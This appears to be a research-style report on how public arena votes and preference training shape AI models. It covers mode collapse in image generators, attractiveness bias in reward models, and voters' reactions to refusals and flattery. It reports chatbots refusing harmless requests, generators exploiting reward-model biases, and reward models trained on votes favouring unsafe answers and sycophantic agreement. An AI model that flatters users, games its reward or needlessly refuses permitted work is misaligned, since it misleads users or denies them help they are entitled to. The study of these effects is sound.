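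An arena would find this hard to copy. It can't train proprietary models without their developers' help, and if it tuned every model to please voters, visitors would be comparing models they couldn't use elsewhere. The closest method arenas have is style control. The analysis also leaves out random error and treats ability as a single quantity that training for the test doesn't improve. In an arena, training on votes can make a model better for its users, and it's hard to tell how much of a gain in score reflects that improvement.

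### Paid by the companies it ranks

AI labs pay Arena for evaluations, so it ranks its own customers. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* warns that Arena could lose the public's trust if people thought this relationship influenced the results. Sacra also reports that Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests. Constantin reports in The Next Web that labs routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training.

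Arena responds that the same rules apply to everyone and that outsiders can check its work using its published software and data. It also promised to publish the scores of all models that developers eventually release. The company depends on its reputation too, because labs would have little use for a ranking that people thought was for sale. There is no public evidence that a payment has changed a score.

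These safeguards cover the score calculation better than its inputs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the released data left out battles involving private models, so outsiders can't count how many variants a lab tried before it published one. Arena also has a commercial reason not to limit private testing, because its customers want it. Bond-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay for their ratings. Publishing the number of variants behind each score would let readers judge the likely effect of selection without revealing anything else about the rejected models.

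### When the next votes arrive

In its *FAQ*, Arena invites visitors to try models under codenames and tells them that their feedback can influence "which models move forward". A developer can release the variant that wins and use the conversations to improve the next one. Later visitors then vote on models that developers selected or trained partly using earlier votes.

If developers tune models on votes that favored long answers with headings, a later visitor who asks about a leaking tap may get two long answers with headings. A developer might take the visitor's vote as further evidence that people like long answers, even though there was no short, plain one to choose. Style control would help little, because it estimates the effect of length from pairs of answers that differ in length.

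Older models could provide some of the missing variety, but arenas retire most of them. In a small share of comparisons, an arena could instead show visitors a current model's usual answer beside a short answer from the same model, and leave those votes out of the ranking. Developers would then find out whether people still prefer the style their models learned from earlier votes.

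## How training on votes narrows the look of images

Suppose 60% of voters prefer a photographic fox to a watercolor one. A generator trained on their votes may make photographic foxes nearly every time, because preference optimization exaggerates majorities. The same can happen with lighting, color and faces. This narrowing of a model's outputs toward one popular look is called aesthetic homogenization.

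### How a 60–40 vote becomes 98% of the pictures

A developer who tunes a generator wants high rewards but also wants it to keep what it learned earlier. For each prompt, training therefore usually tries to maximize

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the KL divergence. If an output has probability p in the tuned model and p₀ in the starting model, the KL divergence is the average of log(p/p₀) over the tuned model's outputs. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes that distance.

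To find the best probabilities, imagine moving a little probability from one output to another. The move gains the difference between their rewards, and it costs β times the difference between their values of log(p/p₀). At the optimum no such move helps, so reward − β × log(p/p₀) must be the same for every output. Rearranging gives

p is proportional to p₀ × exp(reward/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a full proof of the formula. The formula is much older than generative models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out. DPO has the same target distribution because it defines reward by rearranging this formula.

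Suppose the starting generator makes photographic and watercolor foxes equally often. A Bradley–Terry model fit to the 60–40 vote scores photographs higher by ln(60/40) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. After training, the odds of a photograph are 1.5 to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so about 98% of the outputs are photographs.

| β | Favored style's share after a 55–45 vote | After a 60–40 vote |
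|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 99.97% |

Only a β of 1 reproduces the voters' split. A rare style can also become the usual one. If the starting generator made watercolors nine times out of ten, the 60–40 vote and a β of 0.1 would still give photographs more than 86% of the outputs. (What counts as a small β depends on how a method scales its rewards, so published values aren't directly comparable.)

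In practice, developers often stop training before they reach the formula's optimum, which preserves some variety. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small β can leave less variety than the formula predicts. If the model can't represent the ideal mix of outputs, training can push it toward a few that reliably earn the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the goal of maximizing average reward. The penalty counteracts the pressure but doesn't remove it, so developers have to tune it carefully.

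If 60% of people prefer photographs and 40% prefer watercolors, the majority style is a sensible choice for a generator that makes one picture and has no information about the user. Always making photographs suits 60% of people, while a random 60–40 mix suits only 52%. Favoring the majority style works less well when the generator offers several pictures to choose from. With a 60–40 mix, a set of four includes at least one watercolor 87% of the time. If 98% of the pictures are photographs, that falls to under 8%, so people who would have picked a watercolor rarely see one unless they ask for it.

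### What happens to a real generator

Users sometimes don't get a different look even when their prompts ask for one. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chen, Hu and colleagues tuned FLUX.1 Dev, an open-weight image generator, to score higher on HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on hired raters' choices. They then gave the tuned model 3,200 prompts that named particular kinds of faces, art styles, layouts or lighting.

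Training with Flow-GRPO raised the generator's HPS-v2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367, but lowered a measure of how many art styles it covered from 0.179 to 0.044. Another method, DanceGRPO, reduced style coverage to 0.130. Generators trained with either method produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and kept their usual look when the prompt asked for black and white.

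The same generator covered more styles before this training, so the training must have caused the loss of variety. The raters were not visitors to a voting site, but the training step works the same way whoever made the choices.

### Photo contests and the training images

People's ratings shaped image generators even before developers began tuning the generators on preferences. Christoph Schuhmann, founder of the nonprofit LAION, made the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, a program that rates pictures from 1 to 10. He trained it partly on scores that amateur photographers gave one another's photos on DPChallenge. LAION used the predictor to filter LAION-5B, its collection of 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images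 that had passed this filter.

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents, including an unlisted video, to reconstruct how Schuhmann built the predictor. About 60% of the predictor's training images came from DPChallenge, with roughly 210 ratings each. Another 34% were images that volunteers generated and rated through a Discord bot, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of those ratings. Eighteen LAION volunteers rated the remaining 6%. Schuhmann chose the predictor's design and the equal weighting of the three datasets largely by what looked best to him.

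Combining the ratings also changed their meaning. DPChallenge members scored each photograph as an entry in a themed contest, and entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The predictor was trained on those scores without the themes, so it may give a picture a low score because it is frightening. It was also trained only on average scores. According to the researchers who compiled the contest data, the photographs that divided voters most were often the unconventional ones, and an average doesn't show that some voters loved them.

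Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on about 330,000 works of art. In a set of 81,444 mostly modern paintings, it scored 208 of 214 street scenes and other works by Édouard Cortès at 6.5 or more. One of 762 Picassos and none of 479 Dalís reached that score. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is closer to measuring photorealism than beauty.

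They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints but nothing from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian departments. This is weaker evidence of a cultural bias, because those departments hold many objects, and a catalog photograph of a bowl differs in kind from a painted landscape. European sculpture and decorative arts did almost as badly, with only one of 37,709 images reaching 6.5.

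Among the filtered web images, those with captions mentioning women were more likely than chance to score 6.5 or more, and those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. Counting words in captions can't show whether the predictor responds to the people or to the type of photograph they appear in. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of four image scorers including this one, favors picture quality as the explanation.

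Auditors disagree about which styles the predictor favors. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) found that it overrates anime and casual snapshots, and attributed this to training images from AI art communities. That finding comes from a small set of example pictures, so the evidence for a preference for realism is stronger. Either way, a generator trained on the filtered images starts with a narrower range of styles, and preference optimization then multiplies the advantage that popular styles already have.

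### Attractive faces

People who compare two portraits may choose the better-looking person instead of the better picture. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested this on 47 participants. Each ranked 20 sets of four faces after being told that AI had generated all of them, though two faces in each set were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". They then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face was, from 0 to 100.

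The main test compared only the two photographs in each set, which should have been about equally realistic. Under both the quality wording (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic wording (p = 0.0006), participants tended to give the higher rank to the person they found more attractive. Chance alone would rarely produce such a pattern, but these p-values don't measure the size of the effect. The effect was larger under the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028), which is closer to Pick-a-Pic's request for a personal preference.

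One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have called a face attractive because they had already placed it first. Flattering photographs may also be better in other ways. Mannering and colleagues checked that none of the real images was labelled "blurry", but they could not match every pair for lighting and composition.

To test how this could affect a leaderboard, the researchers used the participants' rankings to simulate a contest between two "models", one made up of real photographs with an average attractiveness of 34.1 and the other of generated faces with an average of 67.9. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, enough to win 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive instead, at 63.5 against 53.7, they led by only about 12 points. A straight line between these two results would put generated faces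 about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness, so attractiveness seems to explain most of the 124-point lead.

The team ran each simulation 10,000 times, but every run reshuffled choices from the same 47 people, so the small margins of error don't indicate how other people would vote. The contest was also an extreme case, because the researchers chose faces to create a large difference in attractiveness, and every comparison was between faces. If portraits made up a tenth of an arena's comparisons and the models were otherwise equal, the same advantage would add about 12 points.

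#### From voters to reward models

Mannering and colleagues next looked for the same bias in reward models. They took 100 photographs of faces and used software to strengthen or weaken each of 40 features, such as narrow eyes, a hat or general attractiveness. This gave them 16,000 edited images. For four of the five preference-trained reward models, the attractiveness edit correlated most strongly with the score.

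| Reward model | Correlation of score with attractiveness edit | Rank among 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

Attractiveness was not among the top five features for CLIP, the network from which several of these models started. This suggests that the bias comes from preference training. ImageReward has the lowest correlation, perhaps because its raters' instructions stressed fidelity and faithfulness to the prompt.

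The editing software may have changed more than attractiveness, so the researchers also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in two separate datasets, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. This link is weaker than the edited images suggested, but a generator trained to raise its HPSv3 score can still exploit it thousands of times.

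#### An unattractive face on request

Tuning one generator with HPSv2.1 and another with PickScore made both generators' faces more attractive, according to a program trained on people's ratings. The faces also became younger and more often female. Tuning with PickScore turned many nonwhite faces white.

Reward models can even override the prompt. The researchers prompted two generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and raised the HPSv2.1 score with ReNO, a method that adjusts the random noise a generator starts from but not the generator itself. The average attractiveness of the faces, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. The program that measured attractiveness agreed with people's yes-or-no labels only 81% of the time, but an error of that size is unlikely to explain the change in PixArt-α.

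Mannering and colleagues also developed a correction that adjusts each reward score according to the face's predicted attractiveness. The adjustment is meant to make the score depend as little as possible on attractiveness while changing the score as little as possible. They fitted it on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on another 9,000. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across 20 combinations of reward model and generator, the correlation after correction was never above 0.11.

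If badly drawn faces are also unattractive, the correction removes some of the penalty for bad drawing. It would also be wrong for a prompt that asks for an attractive face. The team did not train a generator on the corrected scores, so how much variety the correction would restore is unknown.

### Pictures meant to be ugly

Some people want a picture that most voters would reject, such as a blurred street, clashing colors or a frightened face. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether image models could make such pictures. They had an AI model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request features that raters usually mark down. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version, and reward models had to choose the picture that fit the rewritten version. The same AI model, whose judgments agreed closely with people's, determined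 which choice was correct.

| Scorer | Whose choices it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | nobody's | 96.5% |
| CLIP | nobody's | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic users | 85.1% |
| HPS, first version | Discord users | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | hired raters | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | hired raters | 56.5% |

HPSv3, a later model in the HPS series, scored 38.1%, worse than guessing. BLIP and CLIP, which only match pictures with text, scored highest, so the prompts weren't too hard to understand. The preference-trained models gave too much weight to conventional beauty.

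PickScore and the first HPS did better than the models that learned from hired raters. Both learned from people choosing among pictures made from their own prompts, and someone who has asked for a gloomy street has a reason to choose the gloomy one. This may have taught the models to favor images that follow unusual prompts. Another possible explanation for the first HPS is that it stayed closer to CLIP because it learned from far fewer choices than HPSv2.1 did.

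HPSv3's poor result may come partly from how its builders filtered their data. Raters had to match professional artists' judgments 80% of the time, and training used only pairs on which the raters' agreement passed a 95% threshold. This filtering removes careless answers, but it also removes pictures that people disagree about, which in the photo contests were often the unconventional ones. HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's 1893 painting *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images typically get 10 to 15.

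The generators showed a similar pattern. DanceFlux, a version of FLUX tuned partly on HPSv2.1, often failed to produce what the unusual prompt described. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten prompt fit that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. When Guo and colleagues prompted it for faces with particular emotions, it rendered happy faces well but often produced neutral or cheerful faces instead of angry or sad ones.

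A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore, which is based on public votes, gives a more mixed result. When asked for ugly pictures, it made prettier ones than the untuned version did, scoring 10.7 on HPSv3 compared with 6.5, but it was not significantly more likely to ignore the request.

Google's Nano Banana was much better than FLUX.1 Dev at making ugly pictures on request. Its HPSv3 scores fell by 9.4 points when the prompt asked for an ugly picture, compared with 3.2 for FLUX.1 Dev, and the pictures still showed the right subject. Nano Banana also took first place in LMArena's image-editing ranking by a record margin, so a model can win public votes and still follow such requests. Guo and colleagues accept a popular style as a reasonable default but object when it overrides the user's request.

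### The "AI look"

Many generated pictures share shiny surfaces, bright light, waxy skin and a blurred background. Breunig's *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes how the image company Krea set out to avoid this look with a model called FLUX.1 Krea. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, from the developer of the underlying FLUX models, calls oversaturated textures a known issue in image generation.

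Krea blamed the filters as well as the votes. It found that LAION-Aesthetics favored soft textures, blurred backgrounds, brightness and pictures of women. It also argued that training on everyone's preferences at once produces a style that nobody much likes. It gave the example of one person who loves fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings, whose combined choices match neither person's taste.

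Under the Borda count, a style can win even if few voters rank it first. Suppose 40 of 100 voters rank fashion photographs first, glossy portraits second and line drawings last, while another 40 rank them in the opposite order. The other 20 put glossy portraits first and split evenly over which style comes second. Glossy portraits beat each rival by 60 votes to 40, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives them a score ln 1.5 higher than either rival's. If the three styles start out equally common and β is 0.1, glossy portraits will make up about 97% of the outputs after training, although only 20 of the 100 voters like them best.

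Krea has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells tools with a distinctive style. The test by Guo and colleagues gives the explanation some independent support, since FLUX.1 Krea followed requests for ugly pictures better than the other versions of FLUX they tried. Krea had also tuned that model on preferences, but it used its own team's preferences and started from a version of FLUX that had not been through the usual tuning.

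### Similar answers in text

Language models lose variety in the same way. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that language models trained on human feedback gave less varied answers than versions of the same models trained only on example answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and attributes it to the KL penalty. It proposes a different penalty, meant to make the shares of outputs match people's preferences, as a β of 1 did in the fox example.

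Models from different companies also resemble one another. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked many language models the same open-ended questions and often got strikingly similar replies. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river. Votes can't fully explain this, because the models also learned from much of the same text, and writers have compared time to a river for centuries.

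### Other causes

Image generators also share training data, some of which now comes from other generators. Lee, Millon and colleagues found in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that even a small proportion of AI-generated pictures biased their new model's output, because such pictures are easier to learn than real ones. They built software to remove these pictures. They also stopped using aesthetic scores to select the best images, and used the scores only to discard the very worst.

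Settings can narrow a generator's output without any training. Many generators use classifier-free guidance, which at each step makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. This makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but repeated attempts look more alike, and high settings oversaturate the colors. Some services also rewrite short prompts before the generator sees them. Lee and colleagues found that a prompt rewriter can default to its own safe style.

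A company's own taste can also shape the look of its images. Krea tunes its models on a small set of pictures that its staff chose by hand, and then on the judgments of in-house annotators. Another company could use the same method to produce glossy portraits on purpose, without any public votes.

Comparing a generator before and after tuning, as Chen, Hu and colleagues did, separates the effect of preference optimization from these other causes. Researchers can do this with open models but not with most commercial ones, whose makers don't release the earlier versions. Even for open models, the records are incomplete. Mannering and colleagues found that of the 18 image generators on Arena's open-weight leaderboard in August 2026, ten had gone through preference training, three had not, and the other five had unclear documentation.

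### Getting variety back

The simplest remedy is a larger β, which keeps the generator closer to its starting point but gives up some of the improvement voters wanted. Developers can also combine several rewards. When Chen, Hu and colleagues added CLIP's score for matching the prompt to the HPS-v2.1 reward, Flow-GRPO's style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133, still below the original 0.179.

Their own method, D²-Align, corrects the reward model instead. They had noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered HPS-v2.1's score for an overly glossy picture, bringing the score closer to people's judgment. D²-Align learns a similar adjustment, a list of numbers that it adds to the encoded prompt, and then trains the generator on the corrected scores.

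| FLUX.1 Dev | HPS-v2.1 score | PickScore | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.310 | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.239 | 0.044 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.246 | 0.253 |

Flow-GRPO raised its score on HPS-v2.1, which it trained on, but not on PickScore. This suggests that much of its gain came from exploiting biases specific to HPS-v2.1. D²-Align gained less on HPS-v2.1 but improved on the other two measures. The same researchers designed D²-Align and the diversity test, so a trial on an independent test would be useful.

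Another option is to reward variety directly. Krea added a term to its prompt rewriter's reward that increases when pictures made from the same request differ more from one another. Lee and colleagues tried to phase the term out during training, but the pictures quickly became alike again once its weight was too small, so they had to keep it throughout. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a common style receives a smaller reward each time it appears. In the ideal case, styles then appear in proportion to their original rewards.

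Personal reward models avoid combining different people's tastes. Midjourney's personalization works roughly this way. In 2025 Meihua Dang and colleagues trained an image generator to adapt to a new user from as few as four choices. Its images won 76% of comparisons with the original generator's. Some of that gain may have come from ordinary preference training, since the original generator had not had the same tuning.

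Personalization preserves variety across users, but it can make each person's pictures more alike. People agree with themselves more often than with strangers, so a reward model learns stronger preferences from one person's votes. If someone chooses photographs over watercolors nine times out of ten, and the model initially makes both equally often, training with β at 0.1 would give that person one watercolor in about 3.5 billion pictures.

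## What votes reward in refusals, harmful content and flattery

When a user asks two chatbots how to open a neighbor's door without a key, one may explain how to pick the lock while the other declines. The user votes only on which answer is better, but the vote also reflects an opinion about how a chatbot should behave. Developers who train a model on many such votes teach it how to behave as well as how to write, whether or not they mean to.

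Most comparisons reveal little about a model's conduct. When HUMAINE asked people directly about trust, ethics and safety, they usually called it a tie. But refusals (replies in which a model declines to do what the user asked) are easy to notice, and voters react strongly to them.

### How refusals do against answers

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured this reaction in 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with one question and two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest into five types. An ethical refusal cites the law, safety or decency. A technical refusal cites a limit of the model, such as having no access to today's gold price. A disclaimer mentions a concern or a limit but then attempts the task. The program was right on 88% of the labelled answers it had not seen.

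| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons with normal answers. Answers that voiced an ethical concern but still helped won 27%, so voters seem to mind not getting an answer much more than getting a warning.

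Models that often refuse may also be weaker in other ways, so Pasch adjusted for which model wrote each answer, its length and how closely it matched the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. If a tie counts as half a win, the net drop is about 35 points.

For two evenly matched models, this means refusing in an extra 10% of conversations would lower a model's score by about 24 arena points, the gap between first and seventh place in November 2026. Few models are likely to differ that much in how often they refuse, since ethical refusals made up less than 3% of the answers. Refusing in an extra 3% of conversations would lower the score by about 7 points. The votes were also cast on early chatbots, which may have refused more clumsily than current ones.

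### Which refusals lose least

Voters penalized refusals a little less when the request was clearly harmful. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation software, which flags hate, violence, illegal activity and similar content. On flagged prompts, ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons and lost 43%. On the others, they won 7% and lost 55%.

Part of this difference may not reflect approval, because the other model is more likely to refuse a flagged prompt too, and two refusals tend to end in a tie. Even on flagged prompts, the answer competing with a refusal won about four out of five votes that named a winner. Refusals of requests flagged as illegal did better, winning 15% of comparisons and losing 34%. But the figures for single categories may be unreliable. The paper gives identical results for sexual and violent prompts, which looks like a copying error because it had 42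 of one and 234 of the other.

Pasch also concludes that refusals do better when they engage with the request and give reasons. The evidence is indirect, because the study measured length and similarity to the prompt, not whether the refusal gave reasons. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, but extra length also raised the win rate of answers in general by 8 points, so voters may just have preferred longer answers, as they usually do. Closer similarity to the prompt added only 1.6 points. An arena could test whether reasons help by showing some visitors a bare refusal and others the same refusal with a reason, each against the same competing answer.

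### Refusals and market share

If people dislike refusals this much, a strict developer may lose users to a lenient one. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025), published by the London School of Economics, uses LMArena votes to estimate how refusals affect competition. It models whether a user makes a risky request at all and which answer the user prefers when some models may refuse.

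Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but refused more often than open-source ones. A weaker open-source model can therefore win risky requests just by answering them. If every model had to follow the same moderation rules, open-source models would lose that advantage, and the market could become more concentrated around proprietary models. So Kireyev and Vitorino treat moderation as a trade-off between safety and competition.

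Votes are only a rough guide to market share. Visitors to an arena pay nothing and the site usually picks the two models, so voting against a refusal is a much smaller step than cancelling a subscription. People may also try requests on a free site that they would never make at work, which would overstate risky requests' share of the market.

### Finding out what a dataset rewards

Pasch knew in advance to look for refusals. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds such patterns without researchers having to specify them first.

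The method converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from just 32 features, of which only about four are active in a typical pair. This limit pushes each feature to represent one recognizable difference, such as more emojis. An AI model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words. A second AI model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any description that doesn't fit them. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

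Only the last step uses the votes. The earlier steps establish what a dataset could show. For example, if both answers in every pair were refusals, no number of votes would show what people think of refusals.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics. The features captured about two-thirds of what a reward model could learn from the same votes. In one dataset, annotators had also written their reasons, and 60% of these matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

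| Dataset | How one answer differs from the other | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 points |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a firm opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
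| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |

Refusing had the largest effect on votes of any feature in the Arena data. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest. They found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request while the other had often produced unsafe content, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer.

The result for sexual content stayed the same when the researchers left out every pair with an explicit refusal, so annoyance at refusals can't fully explain it. Some voters evidently wanted that content. Movva and colleagues call this preference potentially unsafe, but whether it is unsafe depends on who is asking, since an adult who requests a love scene for a novel is not obviously harming anyone.

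Arena's voters rewarded behavior that HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, counts against a model. For the harmlessness half, Anthropic told raters to pick the more harmful of two replies and labeled that reply as rejected. Those raters were following an instruction, whereas an arena voter has usually just made the request and wants it met, and people whom the answer might hurt don't get a vote. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that the two groups had different morals.

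Developers often train on several datasets at once, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in those datasets may cancel out or have unexpected effects. Siththaranjan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained one reward model on both halves of HH-RLHF.

### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on Arena's votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, where it had to pick the best answer from several. It was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers.

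The researchers then took the 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and loser in each, and trained the reward model again. Its accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, while its accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. The two Arena releases that supplied the data contain about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small fraction of the votes seems to have caused most of the harm to the model's safety accuracy.

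With a score of 46.2%, the reward model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. The team tested only the reward model and did not use it to tune a chatbot. Swapping the labels also adds 1,000 preferences that are the opposite of what voters chose. Leaving those pairs out would be a milder correction, which might or might not work as well.

The same change moved the scores of 16 of the 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, as one would expect if it had refused more harmful requests than its rivals. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. A large gap between models on a leaderboard may therefore be partly due to how often they refuse requests.

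### Many refusals deserve to lose

People who vote against a refusal often have a fair complaint. In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals answered prompts that the moderation software had not flagged, including lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues tested chatbots on 250 safe questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a program). One version of Llama 2 refused more than a third of the questions.

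Votes against refusals give developers useful, direct evidence that a model refuses requests for no good reason, because the voters are the people who made the requests.

But voters also reject refusals of harmful requests, and those votes look the same as votes against refusals of harmless ones. By Pasch's figures, about three-quarters of the votes that ethical refusals lost were on unflagged prompts. A reward model trained on all of these votes could learn from mostly reasonable complaints that refusing is bad, and then penalize a refusal to help with a scam. This could happen even if nobody voted for a harmful response, though the pairs that Movva and colleagues read show that some people did.

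Developers can separate the two cases by judging how harmful each prompt is before using its votes. They could then keep the votes on harmless prompts and decide some other way what the model should do with the rest. The moderation software misses some harmful requests and flags some innocent ones, so Pasch's 70% is an estimate of how many refusals were needless, and it may be too high.

### Do voters reward flattery?

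Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user who should be corrected. Researchers have often blamed it on human feedback, reasoning that people like to hear that they are right. This is hard to test because agreeing is often correct, as when a user says that water expands when it freezes.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, checked the user's claim before measuring how far each answer agreed with it. An AI model judged whether the claim was valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify, then scored the answer from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit agreement. A related yes-or-no verdict on whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 answers.

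The researchers applied this to up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets. In the Chatbot Arena sample, the user made a claim in 12,759 comparisons. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of these, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The votes therefore lean toward agreement by 8.6 percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
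|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid and factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, as with valid factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. They think the problem lies in particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions.

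That is a fair summary of the averages, but the Arena results are less reassuring than the other two. When users made invalid claims about relationships, where a good answer should push back, Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. An example of such a claim might be a man's insistence that his wife had no right to be upset when he read her messages. The preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when they were low to 16.3 when they were high, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank. The 23.4 figure is uncertain because the paper reports only that each group had more than 100 comparisons. With just 100, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, still leaving a clear preference for agreement.

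An average lean of 8.6 points is small, but it too may grow in training. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time. By the formula from the fox example, a 59–41 preference and a β of 0.1 would raise the more agreeable answers from half of the output to about 97%. This is a worst case, since it assumes that the reward model doesn't learn when agreement is warranted and that nothing else about the answers matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the votes, so we don't know how much flattery these votes would produce.

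Community Alignment shows that people don't always favor the more agreeable answer. Its annotators came from five countries and compared four answers at a time, for a project designed to study differences in values. In about 70% of its pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable, which limits how large the overall gap could be, but even in the other pairs the more agreeable answer won only 52% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena's voters pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about what a good answer should do. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference in results.

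### Flattery without voters

Developers can supplement votes with written criteria. In October 2026, Arena described training image models on 5 million of its own votes combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. This training raised the open-weight model FLUX.2-dev to second place on Arena's leaderboard. For text models, such criteria could in principle reward correcting the user.

In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Nobody mentioned flattery, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team trained one copy of a small model with an AI judge that followed the criteria, and another copy on criteria for the opposite value. Across the 20 values, inappropriate agreement appeared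 in 39.9% of test answers from the models trained on the original values and 36.9% from those trained on the opposites.

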